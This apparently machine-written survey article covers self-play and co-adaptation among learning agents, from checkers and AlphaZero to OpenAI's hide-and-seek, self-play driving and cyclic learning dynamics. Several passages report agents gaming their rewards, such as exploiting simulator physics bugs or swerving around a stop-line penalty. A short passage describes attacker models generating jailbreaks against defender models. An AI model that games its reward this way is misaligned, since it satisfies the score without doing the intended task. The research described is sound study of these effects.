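# Arms Races Among Learning Agents: Self-Play, Co-Adaptation and Self-Generated Challenges

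## How agents become one another's training problem

In an arms race among learning agents, programs that learn from experience compete, and each program's improvement makes the others' problem harder. Researchers have set off such races among board-game programs, simulated robots and, more recently, language models. They are interested partly because a learning program needs something to practise on, and writing exercises for it is slow. A rival that is also learning supplies exercises that nobody has to write. Much of the research is about whether those exercises stay worth doing.

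### Terms

In this field, an agent is a program that observes, acts, and can change its behaviour in response to results. A chess program that adjusts its play after losing is an agent, but a thermostat is not, because it observes and acts without ever changing its rule. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The chess program's policy selects a move for each position, and training changes that policy.

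Most of the work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. A typical example is a program that learns a video game from the score alone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as maximizing the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

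Self-play means training an agent against itself, as when one chess program plays both white and black and learns from both sides. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for play against copies or past versions of the same agent. Others use it for any training in which the opponent is also learning. For example, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to simulated hide-and-seek in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*. The broader sense is more useful for discussing arms races.

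The remaining terms come from game theory, and a penalty kick can illustrate them all. Suppose the kicker shoots left or right, the goalkeeper dives left or right (both as the kicker sees it), and the kicker scores exactly when the keeper goes the wrong way. A goal counts as +1 for the kicker and −1 for the keeper, and a save counts as the reverse. This is a zero-sum game because one side's gain equals the other's loss.

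If the keeper dives left 70% of the time, the kicker's best response, the policy that scores highest against this particular keeper, is to shoot right every time. The kicker then succeeds in 70% of kicks and earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per kick on average. If the keeper instead dives each way half the time, the kicker does equally well shooting left or right. When the kicker also mixes evenly, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and in this one each side earns 0 on average.

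Exploitability is how much a policy gives away compared with equilibrium play. For two-player zero-sum games, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as $\epsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*$, which is what a best-responding opponent earns against the policy $\sigma_1$ minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium. The lopsided keeper has an exploitability of 0.4 and the even one has 0. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a poker player who always folds. In the two-player game, this player gives away 1.5 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets) over the two seats, or 0.75 per game.

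Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability can be a crude measure. In chess, a strong program with one exploitable flaw scores the same as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent. This probably matters more in an arms race, since a weakness does not affect any agent's training until an opponent finds it.

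### The loop

Put two learners into the penalty game, with the keeper still leaning left and the kicker shooting evenly both ways.

1. Trial and error shows the kicker that shots to the right go in more often. The keeper has a weakness, and the kicker has found it.
2. Exploiting the weakness pays, so training shifts the kicker's policy until, say, 90% of shots go right.
3. The keeper now saves only 34% of shots, against 50% before. Always diving right would save 90%, and training pushes the keeper's policy that way.
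4. Once the keeper dives right every time, a shot to the right never scores and a shot to the left always does. The keeper's repair has changed what pays for the kicker, who is back at the first step with a different weakness to find.

The success rate of the kicker's shot to the right fell from 70% to zero because the goalkeeper learned, even though the shot itself got no worse. Zhang and colleagues say that the environment appears non-stationary to each agent, meaning that the same action in the same situation no longer brings the same reward.

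Training on fixed tasks has no such step. Timbers and colleagues use the fact that fixing one agent's policy turns a two-player game into a single-agent task. If the keeper always dives left 70% of the time, the kicker's problem has a right answer, and once the kicker finds it, further practice adds nothing. A longer list of fixed tasks postpones that point, perhaps by a lot, but the list still has a best possible score.

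*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison with a solitaire version of Go. One player puts black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge, and a player who discovers this has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

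The penalty game has only two choices a side, so the fourth step can only send the kicker back to something it has done before. Richer settings can keep producing new problems, and Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation. They separate the strategic choice (shoot left) from the implementation policy, the sequence of elementary movements that carries it out. A simulated robot that has only shot right must learn a new way to place its feet and swing its leg once the keeper starts guarding that side. Each strategic switch by one side therefore gives the other a new motor-learning problem, and working on it may get the learner out of a mediocre habit it would otherwise have kept.

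### The Red Queen

Biologists described this loop before computer scientists built it. They called it coevolution, in which two or more populations change while each is selected for doing well against the others. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country one has to run hard just to stay put. Van Valen started from fossil evidence that, within a given group, a lineage's chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long it had already lasted. This is odd if evolution steadily makes species better at surviving. He proposed that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, whose adaptations cancel its gains.

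*Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with the older picture of evolution as hill climbing, in which a species approaches the best form for a slowly changing physical environment and then more or less stops. The two pictures differ in the same way as training against the learning keeper and training against the frozen one. In *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, Van Valen gave a reason to expect the gains to cancel: the energy available to any set of interacting organisms is roughly constant, so whatever one takes, the others lose.

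In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which may evolve a counter-adaptation. If this goes back and forth, the result can be a runaway escalation. They sorted races by whether the contestants belong to the same species and whether they play the same role. Males that compete for mates share both, and a chess program playing its own copy resembles them. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks differ in both, and an attacker and a defender are closer to this case. The selection pressure can also be unequal. Under what Dawkins and Krebs call the life-dinner principle, a rabbit that loses the chase loses its life while the fox loses only a meal, so selection for speed acts harder on rabbits.

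Biologists disagree about how much of evolution works like this. Brockhurst and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the fossil evidence for constant extinction. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) analysed a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. Brockhurst and colleagues are much more sympathetic to the idea, but even they expect sustained races mainly between antagonists such as hosts and parasites, where selection acts about equally on both. Plain competitors tend to diverge until they hardly affect each other. The biology therefore gives no reason to think that putting rivals together is enough to keep them improving.

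### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher usually arranges so that early tasks prepare the learner for later ones. Leibo and colleagues define an autocurriculum as "a self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when interacting adaptive units adapt to one another. An adaptive unit is anything that evolves or learns, such as a species, a reinforcement-learning agent or a society. A challenge is a change in how well one policy does relative to the alternatives. It can be beneficial. For example, animals that reach an uninhabited island may find that a way of foraging that failed on the crowded mainland now feeds them.

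Leibo and colleagues took up the idea because of a bottleneck they call the "problem problem", the labour of building enough varied environments to keep agents learning. They hoped that agents interacting with one another would create some of the challenges themselves, but left open whether those challenges would be diverse enough.

Leibo and colleagues divide challenges by where they come from. An exogenous challenge comes from competition with another unit at the same level, as when a goalkeeper's new habit forces the kicker to adapt. An endogenous challenge arises inside a unit when its parts compete or fail to coordinate. Their biological example is cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense. Their social example is a shared pasture or fishery, where each user gains by taking a little more and together they ruin it. A rule against overuse can help, but somebody has to enforce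 it, and each user would rather somebody else did. Because solving one problem creates another in this way, Leibo and colleagues count internal conflict, along with competition between rivals, as a source of autocurricula.

Whether a challenge is exogenous or endogenous depends on what one counts as the unit. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, but Leibo and colleagues treat self-play as exogenous because the opponent is still a separate player. If the unit is a team of software agents with a shared goal, an agent that leaves the work to its teammates is an endogenous challenge to the team.

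### Escalation, circling, stalling

The challenges agents set one another can get harder over time, with each repair an agent makes demanding more of its opponent than the last. Leibo and colleagues think self-play in Go and chess works this way, with new strategies appearing throughout training. The same few challenges can also recur, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Leibo and colleagues describe this sort of autocurriculum as one that "endlessly chases its own tail".

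The process can also stall, sometimes for a good reason. In games with few strategies, Leibo and colleagues expect it to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent has anything left to exploit. But change also stops when one side wins so completely that everything the loser tries earns the same score, or when the environment contains no further tricks worth learning. Dawkins and Krebs listed similar endings for biological arms races. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and so keep the other from reaching one. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees have. The race may also cycle with no stable end.

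The same pair of rivals can shift from escalation to fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first, the bacteria's resistance and the virus's infectivity both increased. Later the increase stopped, but types of bacteria resistant to particular viruses, and types of virus able to infect particular bacteria, kept replacing one another. Resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness in other ways, and these reductions had apparently accumulated until the bacteria could no longer respond well to selection for more resistance. In soil, where nutrients are scarcer and resistance reduces fitness more, the pair fluctuated from the start.

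### Why language models bring the question back

For a long time these outcomes mattered mostly to people who built game programs, but Zong and colleagues survey a large recent literature in which the learners are agents built on language models. In some of this work, an attacker model writes jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a defender model break its safety rules, while the defender learns to refuse them. In other work, one model writes tasks near the limit of what a second model can solve and adjusts them as the second model improves. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a further stage, "autonomous co-evolution", in which tasks, rewards, environments and policies form one persistent loop and a change in any of them changes the others.

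Zong and colleagues count an interaction as an arms race only if at least two units change and each keeps influencing how the other changes next. Two chatbots that merely exchange messages do not qualify. Their definition of an agent includes both the model and its harness, meaning the memory, tools and prompts around the model, and a change in either one counts. A deployed agent whose model never changes can therefore still take part if it keeps notes on what worked against a rival and acts on them.

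If an attacker and a defender escalate, the defender gets practice against attacks that no human tester thought of. If they circle, the defender may go through expensive training to relearn refusals it once had while it loses others. A stall is the easiest of the three to misread, because attacks stop succeeding both when the defender has become robust and when the attacker has settled on a few stale tricks. Zong and colleagues cite a method that works around the second problem by making attacks stop working once the attacker has found them, so that it has to look for new kinds.

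## Escalation in games and simulated worlds

The clearest cases of escalation come from board games and simulated physical worlds, where researchers could run thousands or millions of contests and watch what changed. In most of these cases, the opponent improved along with the learner.

### Why a well-matched opponent teaches

A beginner at chess will lose to a grandmaster and beat a toddler whatever moves they try, so neither result shows which moves were better. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because a policy changes only when some results are better than others.

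If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the result of a game that the learner wins with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the learner wins half its games and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of them. A fixed opponent is too strong at first and too weak later, so it is useful for only part of the training. A copy of the learner keeps $p$ near one half throughout.

Evenly matched players improve only if their choices affect the outcome and a better choice is close enough to their current behaviour for trial and error to find it. Two people betting on coin tosses are perfectly matched, but they never get better because their choices don't affect their odds. Much of the design work in the classic experiments went into meeting these two conditions.

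### Checkers and backgammon

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers program learning from games against itself. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted terms, such as which side had more pieces. Samuel had little success when one program learned while playing both sides, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and received Alpha's weights if Alpha won. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor way of playing.

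In a first series of 28 games, Alpha went from an extremely poor player to what observers called "a better-than-average player". It won three, six, five and two games in successive groups of seven, a record that didn't reflect this improvement, presumably because Beta kept inheriting Alpha's gains. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much stronger program that still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

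Samuel supplied the 38 terms from which the program picked 16, and he fixed the piece-advantage term himself. He noted that reversing the sign of that term would have made the same procedure produce a better and better player of give-away checkers. He wanted the program to create its own terms but found no satisfactory way to do it.

A neural network turned out to be one way. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a backgammon program whose network took in the number of pieces at each point on the board and estimated the outcome of the game. The network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. After each move, its weights $w$ changed by

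$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k,$$

where $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) makes the correction fade for earlier positions. If the estimate jumps after a move, the rule pulls the estimates for the preceding positions the same way. At the end of the game, the real result takes the place of the next estimate.

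Tesauro's backgammon network began by playing randomly against itself, and its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and to play safe, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. The dice probably helped by forcing even a very weak player into new positions. After 200,000 games, the best network of this kind played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

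For the version that became famous, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and later a short look-ahead search and a 1970s formula for deciding when to double the stakes. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Robertie thought that in a few cases the program had found better strategies than top players used. Near-championship play thus took expert knowledge as well as self-play, which had reached a strong intermediate level with only the board position as input.

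### Evolved opponents

Daniel Hillis applied the idea to a problem with no opponent. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons between pairs of positions in a sequence, where each comparison swaps the two items if they are out of order. The network must sort every possible sequence, ideally with few comparisons. The best human design for sequences of 16 items used 60. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990), Hillis evolved such networks by copying the better ones with random changes. Without evolving opponents, this produced a network with 65 comparisons.

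Hillis then evolved the test inputs too, scoring each set of tests by how often it made networks fail. Once most networks could sort a test, it no longer scored well and harder ones replaced it. The best network now had 61 comparisons. Hillis had given every network the 32 comparisons with which the best known designs began, so evolution had to find only the rest. The experiment is unusually easy to judge because sorting has a fixed standard, by which a network with 61 comparisons is better than one with 65 no matter what either evolved against.

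In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures as well as their behavior. Two creatures made of jointed blocks started on opposite sides of a cube, and each scored by ending up closer to it than its rival. Sims wrote the physics, the building blocks and the scoring rule. Some of the creatures that evolved toppled onto the cube, reached for it with long arms or wrapped themselves around it, while others shoved the rival away. The best way to win depended on the rival's body, so it kept changing as the rivals evolved.

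### Go, chess and simulated wrestling

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017), dropped the expert features and the recorded games. Its network took a Go position as input and produced move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and the move it selected was usually better than the network's first choice. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from, and self-play kept the games even.

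After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later replaced some of them with its own. It learned only late in training to read ladders, which are zigzag chases that human beginners meet early.

AlphaZero (2018) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go. It overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. The designers supplied the rules, the search and the network's architecture, and the programs learned the strategy themselves. Researchers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

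Even random players can finish a game of Go and produce a winner, but a novice in a physical contest can't stand up. Trapit Bansal and colleagues faced this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" wrestled, blocked each other's path, or took and saved penalty kicks. Two evenly matched novices who both fall over learn little about wrestling, so the researchers added rewards for basic movement early in training and gradually removed them until only winning counted.

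Humanoids trained to wrestle settled into a low, wide stance and learned to charge, and kickers learned to feint. A wrestler also stayed upright when the researchers applied strong forces it had never encountered, while a humanoid trained only to walk fell over. The wrestler had evidently learned balance from being shoved by opponents, and that balance carried over to a different task.

### Hide-and-seek

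*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes probably the best-known escalation among learning agents. The OpenAI researchers put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

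After that, every hider received +1 at each step if all hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received a penalty of 10 for leaving the play area. They received no reward for using boxes or ramps, yet their strategies went through six phases.

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
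3. About 75 million games later, seekers moved ramps up to the shelter and jumped in.
4. Another 10 million games on, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing.
6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

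Each new strategy responded to the previous one. Seekers had no use for ramps until there were walls to get over, and their use of ramps then gave hiders a reason to hide them. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final strategy, so box surfing surprised them. The hiders' last defence, locking everything, was only partly effective because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

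The arms race required a lot of computing. With the default settings, agents needed 132.3 million games over 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Runs that used a quarter as much data per update never reached that stage. During training, a second network that estimated how well the game was going was given information about the whole arena, including what walls hid from the agents. Without that information, agents never got past ramp use on the same computing budget.

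The escalation also depended on the arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, four phases appeared instead of six. With no walls and one player per side, only two appeared, and hiders carried boxes as shields instead of building with them. The agents invented the tactics, but the researchers had built a world in which boxes make good walls, ramps reach over them, and opponents can't undo a lock. Baker and colleagues say the arena allows only a limited range of strategies, and the agents would probably not get past the six phases unless the arena changed.

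Agents also exploited features of the environment that its designers hadn't intended. Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along whether or not its feet are on the ground, so an agent that grips the box it is standing on can drive it around. Some hiders fled the arena behind a box, and others exploited errors in the simulated physics. In a variant where hiders had to guard food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in. Cheating and ingenuity are hard to distinguish here because both earn reward in the same way.

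To test whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything general about objects or only how to win the game, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks. They compared them with agents starting from scratch and with agents trained to seek out rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at tracking how many boxes had gone out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around an object more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though building shelters had been a central part of the hundreds of millions of games they had already played.

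On tasks that involved handling objects, agents from the first phase, before any tool use, transferred about as well as agents from the sixth. Baker and colleagues think that the agents reused ways of perceiving the scene, while their building skills stayed tied to the game. The agents' strategies escalated over the six phases of hide-and-seek, but these tests offer little evidence that their general ability grew.

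### Learning to drive in traffic that learns

Self-play has since been applied to driving, where people already know what good behaviour looks like. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without human driving data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one network controlled up to 150 road users at once, from pedestrians to trucks. Each had its own destination, size and mixture of rewards, and couldn't see the others' goals or rewards. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

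The policy learned skills in stages. In a test on a road where an accident had closed all lanes but one, cars left their lanes and crashed after $10^8$ training steps. After $10^9$ they avoided collisions, but only cars already on the right got through. Cars began to merge at around $5 \times 10^9$ steps, and by $10^{11}$ every car merged reliably. The finished policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks it hadn't trained on. When all the traffic followed the same policy with its settings adjusted to favour safety, a car went 17.5 years on average between incidents. That figure comes entirely from simulation and shows only that the policy drives safely among copies of itself.

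The policy learned little from most of this experience because the outcome of driving straight along a quiet road is almost certain, like that of a lopsided chess match. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded about 80% of their data because the results were too close to what the policy already expected, which made training 2.3 times faster.

The researchers call their reward minimalistic, but it had nine terms, including penalties for running red lights and for reversing. They also kept red lights short in training, so that running them would save little time, and made some drivers brake at random or briefly fail to see other cars. Merging and three-point turns emerged from self-play, but the designers built in the incentive to stop at red lights.

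In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) show how self-play policies can exploit a gap in the reward. They trained policies similar to Gigaflow's, but much smaller, on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and scored about 30 out of 100 on a benchmark where Gigaflow had scored 93. This isn't a clean replication, because the policies had less training and different maps, but its failures are informative. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line before driving on.

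The rewards did not specify which car should give way at a junction, but by competing for road space the cars learned to negotiate and avoid each other. In 63 tests with two cars on course to collide, none collided. The cars did not, however, learn the human rule that the side road gives way to the main road. The car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases, and hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one test.

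Self-play alone can't teach cars which side of the road the locals drive on, because a population that always drives on the left has no more crashes than one that always drives on the right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, reduced the reward to +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, then added a penalty for straying from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. In traffic replayed from recordings of real drivers, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% with pure self-play to 0.7%. The cars also slowed down, taking 64 steps on average to finish a trip instead of 38.

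Cornelisse and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the other drivers are learning, and found that each kind of agent did best with the kind of partner it had trained with. Agents trained only against recorded traffic, which never reacts, caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of trips among recorded drivers, fewer than the self-play agents did. Among copies of themselves, they caused collisions in 0.8–1.2% of trips, compared with 0.2% or less for self-play agents given at least 30 minutes of human data.

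Interest in the method is growing anyway. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a driving policy to it, and the self-driving truck company Plus says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains its trucks with self-play. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained by self-play steered back from the edge of the road in a situation where a policy trained by imitation drifted off it. Such positions come up often in self-play but rarely in recordings of expert driving. However, any learner that is free to make its own mistakes would also encounter them, regardless of how the other vehicles are controlled.

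*TerraZero* (2026) gives the usual argument for using traffic that learns, which is that the other cars improve along with the policy. *DriveZero* (2026) tested this fairly directly. In one version, only the agent's own car followed the learning policy. In the other, the same policy also drove up to ten cars around it. The self-play version showed no consistent advantage, even though it trained for twice as many updates. Rule-following traffic probably already gave the agent most of the difficulty it could use. Drivers gain little by outwitting each other, so there may be less room for escalation in driving than in hide-and-seek.

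## Why strategies go in circles

Each new strategy in hide-and-seek beat the one it answered. The same is true of each move in the sequence rock, paper, scissors, rock, and an agent that compares itself only with its latest opponent would appear to improve equally in both cases. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats every earlier version. When this assumption is false, an agent can beat its previous version at every step and still return to its first strategy.

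### Ratings and what they leave out

Suppose both sides choose from the same list of strategies, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average score of strategy $i$ against strategy $j$. Because the game is zero-sum, $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. Balduzzi and colleagues show that any such table splits into two parts:

$$A_{ij} = r_i - r_j + C_{ij}.$$

The rating $r_i$ is strategy $i$'s average result against the whole list, counting a tie with itself. The difference $r_i - r_j$ is the transitive part, the expected score if every strategy had a fixed strength. $C_{ij}$ is the cyclic part, the rest of the score. For each strategy, it adds up to zero over all opponents, so a strategy that does better than the ratings imply against one opponent must do worse than they imply against another.

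Suppose strategy A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.2. A's rating is (0 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133, B's is (−0.6 + 0 + 0.4)/3 = −0.067, and C's is (0.2 − 0.4 + 0)/3 = −0.067.

| Pairing | Result | Rating gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C against A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A has the highest rating but loses to C, which is tied for the lowest. An agent that starts with A and always switches to whatever beats its current strategy goes to C, then B, then back to A. Each new strategy beats the previous one, by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in turn, but the agent ends up no stronger than it started. Rating gaps add up to zero around any closed loop, so the total margin of 1.2 comes entirely from the cyclic part.

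A learner circles only when the cyclic part outweighs the differences in strength. If A did 0.3 better against each of the others, it would beat B by 0.9 and C by 0.1. The cyclic part would still be 0.4, but the learner would stay with A because nothing beats it.

The split also depends on choices that have nothing to do with how the strategies play. Adding a second copy of C to the table brings A and B level, at 0.05 each. Changing the units also changes the split. Suppose one chess player has odds of 3 to 1 against a second, the second has 3 to 1 against a third, and the first has 9 to 1 against the third. The three have a consistent order, and the cyclic part is zero in log-odds, but it is 0.033 in win probabilities (75%, 75% and 90%). Balduzzi and colleagues allow either scale, so a small cyclic part is weak evidence of a cycle. They also warn that a real cycle can be missed, because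 someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is simply better.

In their "disc game", an agent can become more exploitable as it learns to beat its opponents. Each strategy is a point in a disc, and $\mathbf{v}$ earns $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$ against $\mathbf{w}$. A point therefore beats every point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and wins by more when both are far from the centre. The centre ties with every point and is the equilibrium. In a disc of radius 1, a strategy's exploitability equals its distance from the centre.

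Suppose an agent practises against its current self and each time takes a small step in the direction that improves its score fastest. That direction is clockwise, at right angles to the line from the centre, so a straight step along it ends slightly farther out. If each step is a tenth of the agent's current distance from the centre, an agent that starts at distance 0.1 takes about 460 steps to reach the rim and circles the centre about seven times on the way. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but exploitability rises from 0.1 to 1.

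### Orbits, spirals and averages

In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. An agent that always plays the best response to its previous version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. At every step, one move always beats it, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. But its average strategy over a full cycle is the equilibrium.

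This is a coincidence that comes from the game's symmetry. In the A, B, C example, the same rule also spends a third of its time on each strategy, but A beats that mixture by 0.133. The equilibrium is to play A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time, even though C is tied for the lowest rating.

Most learning programs change their policies more gradually. A standard model of gradual learning, called follow-the-regularised-leader, keeps a running total $y$ of what each move would have earned. It then plays the mixture $x$ that maximises $\langle y, x\rangle - h(x)$, where $\langle y, x\rangle$ is the mixture's total score and $h$ penalises concentrating on a few moves. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied two players who both learn this way in continuous time, in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that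 uses every move. From almost any starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, so they never settle.

The proof uses a kind of distance between each player's policy and the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the winning player moves away from equilibrium at a rate equal to its winnings, and the loser moves towards it at the same rate. The total distance stays constant, so the players can't move away without limit. A set of nearby starting points also keeps the same volume, measured in the players' running totals, so it can't shrink to a single point. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a system with bounded movement and constant volume keeps returning.

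Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if no equilibrium uses a move, the probability that these learners play it goes to zero. The learners keep circling among the remaining moves, and they settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player always plays the same move in it.

Real programs learn in steps, and multiplicative weights is the stepwise version of one of these continuous rules. It multiplies the probability of each move by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the move's latest payoff and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The two versions behave differently, contrary to what some researchers had expected. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that with any constant step size, play drifts away from equilibrium to the boundary, where some moves have almost no chance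 of appearing. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) found the same movement away from equilibrium even when the steps get smaller over time.

The drift appears after a single learning step. An agent starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, against a copy of itself. The product of the three probabilities indicates how close the agent is to equilibrium, where the product reaches its maximum of 0.0370. It starts at 0.0313, and continuous learning would keep it constant. One step of multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1$ changes the strategy to 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors, and the product falls to 0.0298. As in the disc game, a finite step along a curved path ends slightly outside the curve.

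*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends earlier negative results to almost all zero-sum games, showing that play under multiplicative weights does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. One of its two main theorems does not cover classic rock-paper-scissors, although the earlier results do.

These findings all concern the players' current policies. The textbook result that learning converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games is about policies averaged over time. A player's regret is the average gap per round between what the best fixed policy would have earned and what the player earned. If both players' regret shrinks to zero, their average policies approach an equilibrium. For continuous learners, regret falls quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, while their current policies keep orbiting. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* compares this use of "converge"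 to saying that the moon converges to the earth.

Even rules that spiral outwards can have good averages. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players learn from randomly drawn moves, and their average policy comes close to equilibrium while their current policy moves towards the boundary. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* describes a similar result for gradient descent with fixed steps when each player has two moves. After a finite number of rounds, at least one player in every round uses a single move instead of mixing, but regret per round still goes to zero.

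An average is little help to someone who wants a usable program, because training normally ends with the current policy. Playing the average would require keeping the old policies and drawing one at random for each game. The current policy does reach equilibrium under some rules, such as the "optimistic" variant of multiplicative weights that Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) analysed in *Last-Iterate Convergence*.

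### When the path is chaotic

The paths that strategies follow can be unpredictable, even in a simple game. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game*, studied a generalised rock-paper-scissors in which ties can also count towards the score, with two players who gradually shifted towards the moves that scored well. Some starting points led to simple paths and others to chaos, in which two runs that begin almost identically soon become very different. According to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), the chaotic and regular paths are so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce.

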